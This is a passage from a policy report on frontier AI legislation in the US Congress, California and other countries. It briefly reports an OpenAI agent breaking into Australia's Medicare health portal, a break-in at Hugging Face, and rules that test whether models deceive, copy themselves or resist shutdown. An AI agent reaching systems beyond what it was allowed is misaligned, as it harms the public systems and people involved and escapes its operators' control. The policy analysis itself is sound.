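The bill also does not make the override depend on the federal duties, though one sentence could do so. A company could argue in court that compulsory safety reports violate its right to free speech. If it won, the court would strike down the federal duties but might leave the override in place, in which case developers would not have to report to anyone.

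ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets out the terms on which the advocacy group would accept federal pre-emption of state law. Congress would first have to adopt government standards and testing like those in ARI's plan. Pre-emption would then cover only the exact function Congress had taken on, and following the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits. Those terms are sensible, because a state that gives up its power to act needs some assurance that the federal government will act instead.

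### Republicans

In September, Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium on development would cause America to lose its lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes both men.

Trump's administration has been less relaxed than that sounds. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett talked of an order that would allow future models to be released only "after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. Compliance with the order that followed in June was voluntary, though the Commerce Department shut off Anthropic's models ten days later. In October the White House set up a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National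 Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Trump generally opposes duties written into law but is comfortable with powers he can use case by case. In the same post that dismissed guardrails, he boasted of the "tremendous" regulatory power the government already had over AI companies.

Senate Republicans are more open to a law. John Thune, the majority leader, said that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He also said that the threats were real and the president was "not really dug in" (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Thune has been working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Cruz has joined the talks. A draft under negotiation that month went well beyond a light national standard. It would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block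 unsafe models and overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Other Republicans have joined Democrats in sponsoring bills on testing and shutdown powers. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut want the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he would like "a little more process around it". In the House, Nathaniel Moran of Texas and the Democrat Ted Lieu of California have a bill to require a kill switch in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee on energy and commerce, also supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue" and has partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act.

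The FRONTIER Act has three Republican sponsors (Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana) and three Democratic ones (Trahan, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia). Franklin stressed that it targets only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In August, Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models.

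### Democrats

Nearly all Democrats active on AI policy want stronger rules. They disagree about how strong the rules should be and whether to accept federal pre-emption of state laws in exchange.

Trahan has suffered the most politically for her compromise. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a leading House Democrat undercut her June draft within a week. Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) reports that party leaders resented her bypassing them and that many Democrats consider the override unacceptable. Yet in September Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited her work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI. Trahan says her bill should "just be the start", and argues that it would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public can see it, instead of inside the security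 agencies.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is due to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. In October she published a framework for constant oversight of frontier models by government and independent experts, which did not mention pre-emption. Adam Thierer, an analyst who favours lighter regulation, replied that there would be no compromise until she took pre-emption seriously. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs have outlined a bill for a federal agency that would set standards and have an emergency switch. Both said they disliked the FRONTIER Act because it overrides state laws.

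Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Elissa Slotkin, a centrist Democratic senator from Michigan, has also called for a pause, so support is no longer limited to the left. She wants a joint committee modelled on the one Congress created for atomic energy in 1946.

### The companies

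ARI notes that the three leading developers have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. All three want a national law but differ on what should be in it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, unlike most of its rivals. Anthropic's leaked October draft would override the three states' frontier laws much as the FRONTIER Act would, but Hashim points out that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk.

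Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said he would accept a verifiable and "truly global" pause, though he thinks China is unlikely to join one. In the meantime, he wants democracies to control the pace of AI development through strong regulation. Microsoft recently proposed government evaluation of advanced models and legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities.

The split is clearer in political funding than in the blueprints. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have funded Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes state-by-state regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, distrusts all of them. He complains that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and fund the politicians who vote on those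 laws.

### Where the federal bills stood

Congress had passed none of the main proposals by early December.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main idea | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Reports, audits and emergency orders, with a narrow override | Introduced in July, not passed |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Wider AI law with a three-year override | Draft, not introduced |
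| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Federal standards for AI | Text not released, talks stalled in September |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Testing by the Energy Department | Introduced, not passed |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Kill switch and shutdown orders | Introduced, not passed |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran (R) | Reports to the Commerce Department within seven days | Introduced, not passed |
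| Cantwell framework | Cantwell (D) | Constant government and independent oversight | Outline only |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban and pause | Introduced, not passed |

House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a floor vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Cruz said that he was frustrated by the lack of agreement with Democrats and that his committee could not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

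### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers in November, so from January they will run the committees, decide which bills get a vote and be able to make executives testify. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Casar wants AI executives questioned under oath. Lofgren, who opposed SB 1047, hopes to chair the House science committee. In October she and other senior Democrats asked five companies to describe their security practices and list cases where their AI tools did things the designers had not intended. Answers to such questions could give Congress much of the information a reporting law would, at least about past incidents.

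Passing a law will still be hard. Trump can veto it, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber (290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes), so Democrats would need many Republican votes. They could also attach AI rules to a bill the government needs, such as the annual defence bill, which Scalise tried to use to pass pre-emption. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, thinks a law is much more likely than people expect, partly because a crisis could change votes quickly.

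The victory also makes the bargain over pre-emption harder to strike. Cantwell will have more say over any Senate bill, and Democrats who expect to win the White House in 2028 may prefer waiting to offering Republicans anything. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues against waiting. The state laws slightly weaken the case for acting quickly, since some rules will apply in the meantime, but none of these laws can stop a dangerous release. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to continue even if Congress agrees on a standard.

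In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. That figure doesn't show what voters would give up to get a federal law, so Cantwell, Thune and Sanders could all cite it in support of their positions. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, has named electricity bills near data centres among his priorities, an issue that is easier to explain to voters than a safety framework. Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, are starting a House caucus on AI safety, which should at least give members of both parties a place to negotiate.

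### California's newest bills

California's legislators opened their new session on 7 December with two bills that go well beyond SB 53. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes both. Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, are backing the bills.

AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would make developers assess and address severe threats before they release a model or use it internally. The state, not the developer, would choose the outside evaluators. The bill would restore the compulsory checks that Wiener gave up in 2025 and add an emergency power for the Office of Emergency Services to order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

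SB 27, by State Senator Josh Becker, targets recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Developers would report monthly how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and serving customers, and an independent party would check the figures. The same office could cap the computing power used for frontier research, set a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. No law described so far regulates the pace of research this directly.

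Both bills would let a disaster agency with no AI laboratory make very large decisions. An official who suspended a training run by mistake could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, and one without the expertise to judge the danger might never dare to suspend a run. The legislature would need to fund a technical team for the agency as well as grant it these powers.

Federal pre-emption could remove much of this before it takes effect. For three years, the June draft would block both bills' rules on developing models. The FRONTIER Act would probably override AB 1's rules on evaluators and SB 27's on monthly reports, since they concern audits and transparency, but it seems to leave California free to suspend a model. Anthropic's leaked draft would take away that power too. Companies that were content with SB 53 now have a much stronger reason to want a federal law, so Democrats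 may finally be able to ask for something substantial in exchange.

Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign these bills. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. A California bill signed next autumn would normally take effect in January 2028, so legislators who share his view would have to pass them as urgency measures, which requires a two-thirds vote.

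## What other governments have chosen

Outside the United States and China, most governments have to regulate models that foreign companies built. The European Union does this through binding law, and South Korea has a similar but weaker law. Japan, India and Canada rely mainly on guidance. Australia did too until an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare portal, and it now plans to create a regulator. China has its own developers and checks their products before the public can use them.

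| Government | Safety reporting | Regulator | AI leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding | AI Office, inside the Commission | A Commission vice-president |
| South Korea | Binding for the largest models, with fines suspended until at least 2027 | Science ministry | A committee chaired by the president |
| Japan | Guidance, with checks on suppliers to government | None for AI | A headquarters led by the prime minister |
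| China | Filing and safety tests before public launch | Cyberspace Administration | The economic planning agency coordinates adoption |
| Australia | Planned | Planned | Office of AI and chief AI officers |
| Canada | Voluntary code | None for AI | AI minister |
| India | Guidance, plus general cyber incident reports | None for AI | A group drawn from several ministries |

Most of these governments' efforts to speed up regulators predate their AI policies. Japan has run regulatory sandboxes since 2018 and South Korea since 2019. The Centre for Regulatory Innovation in Canada's Treasury Board pays for regulators' experiments, much as Britain's office does.

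### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison so far. It covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Britain and every country in the table except China. It excludes any jurisdiction that was home to a developer that had trained a model above California's compute threshold. Outside estimates put France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below that threshold. The researchers chose the twenty for regional spread and for the languages they could read, so the sample is not representative.

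The team read official texts published up to 30 July 2026 and recorded each provision on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, banning or monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Only 85 (22%) were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil had more than half of those. About half of the jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own.

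Even the figure of 85 overstates how much these governments require of developers. Britain has 12 binding provisions, all in its online safety and crime laws, and none puts a duty on the company that built the model. Brazil's provisions cover courts, elections and crime. Schwab and colleagues found only two laws in force, the EU's and South Korea's, that make developers throughout the economy assess the risks of their models. Both also require evaluation, although the study's abstract attributes that requirement only to the EU. The EU is also the only one with a binding duty on developers for serious incidents. France and Germany have these duties only because EU law applies there.

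The study leaves out defence and national security, and it doesn't measure whether anyone complies with the requirements it records. Its definitions draw heavily on EU law, which helps the EU score well. An AI model helped extract about four-fifths of the records, though a researcher checked each one against the original text.

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AISI has unusual skill and access to models, but it lacks that power, like the other bodies outside the EU.

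### What the EU delayed and what it kept

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for frontier models and for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed to comply with the rules were not ready.

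The frontier duties stayed in place, and the Commission gained its power to enforce them on schedule in August. It was sensible to treat these duties differently from the high-risk rules, which affect thousands of businesses, many of them small. The frontier duties affect a few very large companies that already had the Code of Practice to work from.

The amendment did change some things for frontier developers. It deleted the Commission's power to give a code "general validity", which it could have used to extend the Code of Practice to companies that had not signed it. It also lets a defined group of companies report serious incidents directly to the AI Office instead of through national authorities. Schwab and colleagues point out that signing the Code does not give a developer a legal presumption of compliance. Only an official European standard could do that, and none exists yet for general-purpose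 models.

CSIS notes that European law still covers more risks and harms than any American state law. The AI Office therefore has more grounds to act, but its small team also has more to monitor.

### South Korea's law and its high threshold

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. The developer of a covered model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country whom officials can contact.

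Enforcement is light. If a developer skips its risk assessment, the ministry can investigate and order it to comply, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. Even the maximum fine is very small. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which ends in January 2027, so that companies could learn the rules.

The larger weakness is that the duties may cover almost no companies. They apply only to a model that passes the compute threshold, uses the most advanced technology and poses a serious enough risk. When the law took effect, officials acknowledged that no model in the world met all three conditions. Models have grown since then, so some may now qualify. But companies have hardly had to comply yet, so South Korea is weaker evidence than it first appears that a medium-sized country can impose safety duties without losing access to models.

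The Act has no channel for reporting serious AI incidents to government. Schwab and colleagues found South Korea's only reporting provision in guidelines for the financial sector, which ask banks and similar firms to tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident threatens or might threaten the financial system. They cover near misses, which few rules anywhere do, but they are voluntary and do not apply to AI developers. The government was consulting on further rules for developers of the largest models when the study ended.

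### Japan and India

Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, mainly promotes AI research and use. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister. The government can investigate when AI violates people's rights and can advise the companies responsible. The law contains no fines and does not require developers to publish a safety framework or report incidents.

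This would be very weak in many countries, but Japanese companies tend to take official guidance seriously. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert cited guidance on telecoms suppliers that named no company, although everyone knew which one it meant. That is one person's account, and it is unclear whether an American AI company would respond the same way.

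Japan has firmer control over the AI its government buys. Under a 2026 guideline, a ministry buying generative AI must complete check sheets on the supplier's testing. The ministry verifies the system before release and again after a major model update. A developer that refuses to answer can lose the contract, so officials get evidence without a new law. But the guideline does not help with dangerous models the government is not buying.

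India's government has decided against a new AI law for now. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and propose a national database of AI incidents. Reporting to the database would carry no threat of a penalty. India was the only jurisdiction in the study to leave out penalties deliberately, hoping companies would be more open. But an AI developer in India, unlike an American pilot, faces no penalty that reporting would help it avoid, so it has less reason to report.

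India has strict rules on cyber incidents and online content, but they apply to the organisation that was attacked or the platform that carried the content. Organisations must report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours, and the government's cyber agency has added AI-assisted attacks to the list. Since February 2026, online platforms have had to label AI-generated content and remove illegal material faster. In the study, none of India's five provisions on incident reporting applied to the company that built the model.

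### China's filing system

China started with public chatbots. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a safety assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration. Officials have approved several hundred services. The process works as a licence in practice, because a company that launches without approval risks having to shut the service down.

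The standard for these assessments is far more specific than anything in SB 53. A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also answer at least 95% of a set of harmless questions, so a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse everything.

Most of the risks in the standard concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and false information. The 2024 version also listed longer-term dangers for developers to pay attention to, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help with biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these. China has shown that a government can write precise tests and make companies pass them, but mainly for censorship and consumer protection. It is much harder to write tests for whether a model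 has a hidden aim or could help someone make a new pathogen.

The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. A laboratory could use a powerful model in-house for months without filing. It could also publish a model's weights for foreign users without passing the assessment, as long as it offered no service in China.

China has been slow to pass a broader AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI bill in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but its 2025 plan mentioned only advancing work on AI legislation. On 3 November 2026 the economic planning agency said that China would speed up this work and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The announcement did not include a bill, but the standards could close the gap on internal use if they apply to training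 as well as public services.

### Australia before and after the breach

In September 2024 Australia's industry minister proposed ten mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, but the National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, part of the plan, describes the government's policy as assessing whether existing laws are suitable and taking "targeted action against specific harms". The Attorney-General's Department listed examples of that action, including a digital duty of care, privacy reform and AI safety at work.

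The Australian state of New South Wales has gone further by requiring its agencies to assess the AI they use. Among other things, agencies must consider whether a system can be shut down without resisting and whether it shows signs of deception. Schwab and colleagues found tests of whether people can control an AI system in only two places, New South Wales and India.

In July 2026, still unaware of the breach, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a national framework on copyright, education, jobs and energy. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) reported criticism from within his Labor Party. The firmest rules were for data centres. Large ones would have to put as much power into the grid as they used, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). The government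 also set up an Office of AI to coordinate policy.

In September, OpenAI told the Australian government that its bot had breached a health system. By the 25th, ministers were considering a duty to report such breaches, under laws that would start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On 10 November they went further with a planned AI safety regulator. According to Information Age, it could impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke safety rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cyber incidents quickly. Australia's AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would test the models.

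This gives testing and punishment to separate bodies, as Britain could do with AISI. But Australian developers would face a penalty for refusing the institute's checks, so their cooperation would be less voluntary than it is with AISI. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do the work.

The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One was to consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm, which a company would commit if its model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. The idea addresses a real problem, because hacking laws usually require someone to have intended the break-in, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI intended this one. Prosecutors would still have to show which steps were reasonable, which would be easier once the regulator had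 published standards.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), criticises both the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure and the government's response. Officials had designed and tested their procedures for malicious attacks. They were unsure whether an accidental break-in by an AI agent was something new, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy. Even if OpenAI had reported faster, the people who received the report might have treated it as an ordinary cyber incident. A country that introduces a reporting duty also needs to decide who will recognise an unusual report and pass it on.

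Australia's planned safety duties for frontier AI firms are not yet law. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that ministers had set no date for introducing a bill.

### Canada's voluntary code

Canada made an early attempt to legislate with its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, but the bill never passed. It would have regulated high-impact systems, and the government later proposed adding duties for general-purpose models. Critics, including opposition parties, objected that the bill left too many details to later regulations.

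That left a voluntary code from 2023 for developers of advanced generative AI. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the code has little influence because major frontier developers have not signed it. In its 2026 strategy, *AI for All*, the government promises to expand the country's safety institute, which can study models but not regulate them. The same expert did not expect a general AI law, because the government's priority is to help companies sell AI.

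Canada has therefore chosen the third instrument, an AI minister, but has not given the minister a frontier AI law to enforce. The strategy puts the new money into testing, so the institute may soon know more about dangerous models while no official is able to act on that knowledge.

### Why governments chose differently

A government might be reluctant to regulate AI companies based in its own country. In late 2023, France and Germany tried to replace the EU's planned duties on general-purpose models with self-regulation, partly to protect Mistral and a German developer, Aleph Alpha. Canada's emphasis on commercial success is consistent with this. Schwab and colleagues add that some of the most demanding bills in their sample come from Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil, which have much smaller AI industries than Japan or France. But none of those bills has passed, and strict rules are easier to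 propose than to enact. California, home to most of the leading American developers, has passed a frontier law, and China regulates its own companies closely. A domestic industry seems to affect how strict the rules are more than whether they exist. South Korea's threshold, for instance, is above anything its own companies had trained when the study closed.

A large market makes rules easier to enforce, but a government still has to want them. Market size explains the EU's choices well, since no large developer wants to give up several hundred million customers, but it explains little about other governments' choices. Japan and India each have an economy about twice the size of South Korea's, and neither imposes binding duties on frontier developers. Australia's economy is about the same size as South Korea's, but its plans are tougher.

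Legal tradition is a better predictor of the form the rules take. The EU already regulated products through safety requirements and market surveillance, and it did the same for AI. Japan has long relied on guidance from ministries. Britain, Australia, Canada and India all began by leaving AI to existing regulators. Across the study's twenty jurisdictions, nearly four in five of the bodies involved in governing AI existed before they took on that role. Tradition makes some instruments easier to adopt, but ministers can still choose others. South Korea and Japan have similar legal systems but made different choices, and Australia is now moving away from its reliance on existing regulators.

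The Korean law passed with 260 of 264 votes less than two weeks after parliament had impeached the president, so party politics does not explain it. In Japan the largest opposition party supported the promotion law, while the Communist Party voted against it. Politics mattered more in Chile, where two experts told Schwab and colleagues that the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported the previous government's AI bill.

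A recent incident best explains Australia's choice. In less than two months after the breach became public, the government went from policies on data centres and copyright to proposing a safety regulator. Ministers were already preparing AI legislation, which made it easier to add the new duties. Britain's amendment on incident reporting also followed an incident, the break-in at Hugging Face. But the EU and South Korea passed their laws before either incident, so a government does not need one to act. The incidents also do not seem to have changed policy in Japan, India or Canada, where no public system had been the victim. People in a country may need to feel that the harm happened to them before an incident changes policy there.

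### Does fear of losing models hold governments back?

British ministers have said openly that the country could lose access to frontier models if it passed a law. There is less evidence that other governments chose their policies because of this fear. Canada's expert pointed to commercial priorities, and Japan and India had other reasons to prefer guidance.

The researcher Anton Leicht thinks it is now counterproductive for countries without a frontier developer to use their laws to constrain frontier companies, because enforcement is politically fragile and Washington will not accept foreign limits. He wants these countries to govern how people use AI instead. Schwab and colleagues, who set out to examine his argument, find that most of them already do this through rules on government purchasing, online platforms and banks. Those rules are worth having, but they would not have stopped OpenAI's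 agent, which nobody in Australia had bought or deployed.

The cost of complying is a better guide to whether a company would leave. The study cites an argument that developers can comply with much of AI regulation country by country, because they can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. A company is therefore unlikely to leave a market over a reporting duty. It also means Australia cannot count on benefiting from European rules, since a developer can give Europeans the full documents and everyone else a shorter version.

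By contrast, when a rule requires changes to the model itself, a developer might find it cheaper to make one safer model for the whole world than a separate one for Europe, and other countries would then benefit without passing a law. It might also delay its release in the strict market. A test before release is closer to this second kind of rule, so a smaller country takes a greater risk by requiring one.

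Australia will try to reduce that risk by making itself more attractive to developers. The government says its safety duties will build trust and bring in investment, according to EconoTimes, and PM&C recommends encouraging frontier companies to set up research and safety work in the country "to maximise leverage". A company with laboratories and staff in Australia would have more to lose by leaving, and a court could more easily collect a fine from it. But the company could also threaten to move those jobs elsewhere. If Australia passes its duties in 2027 and the main developers stay, British ministers will find it much harder to argue that a country of Britain's size cannot have a frontier AI law.
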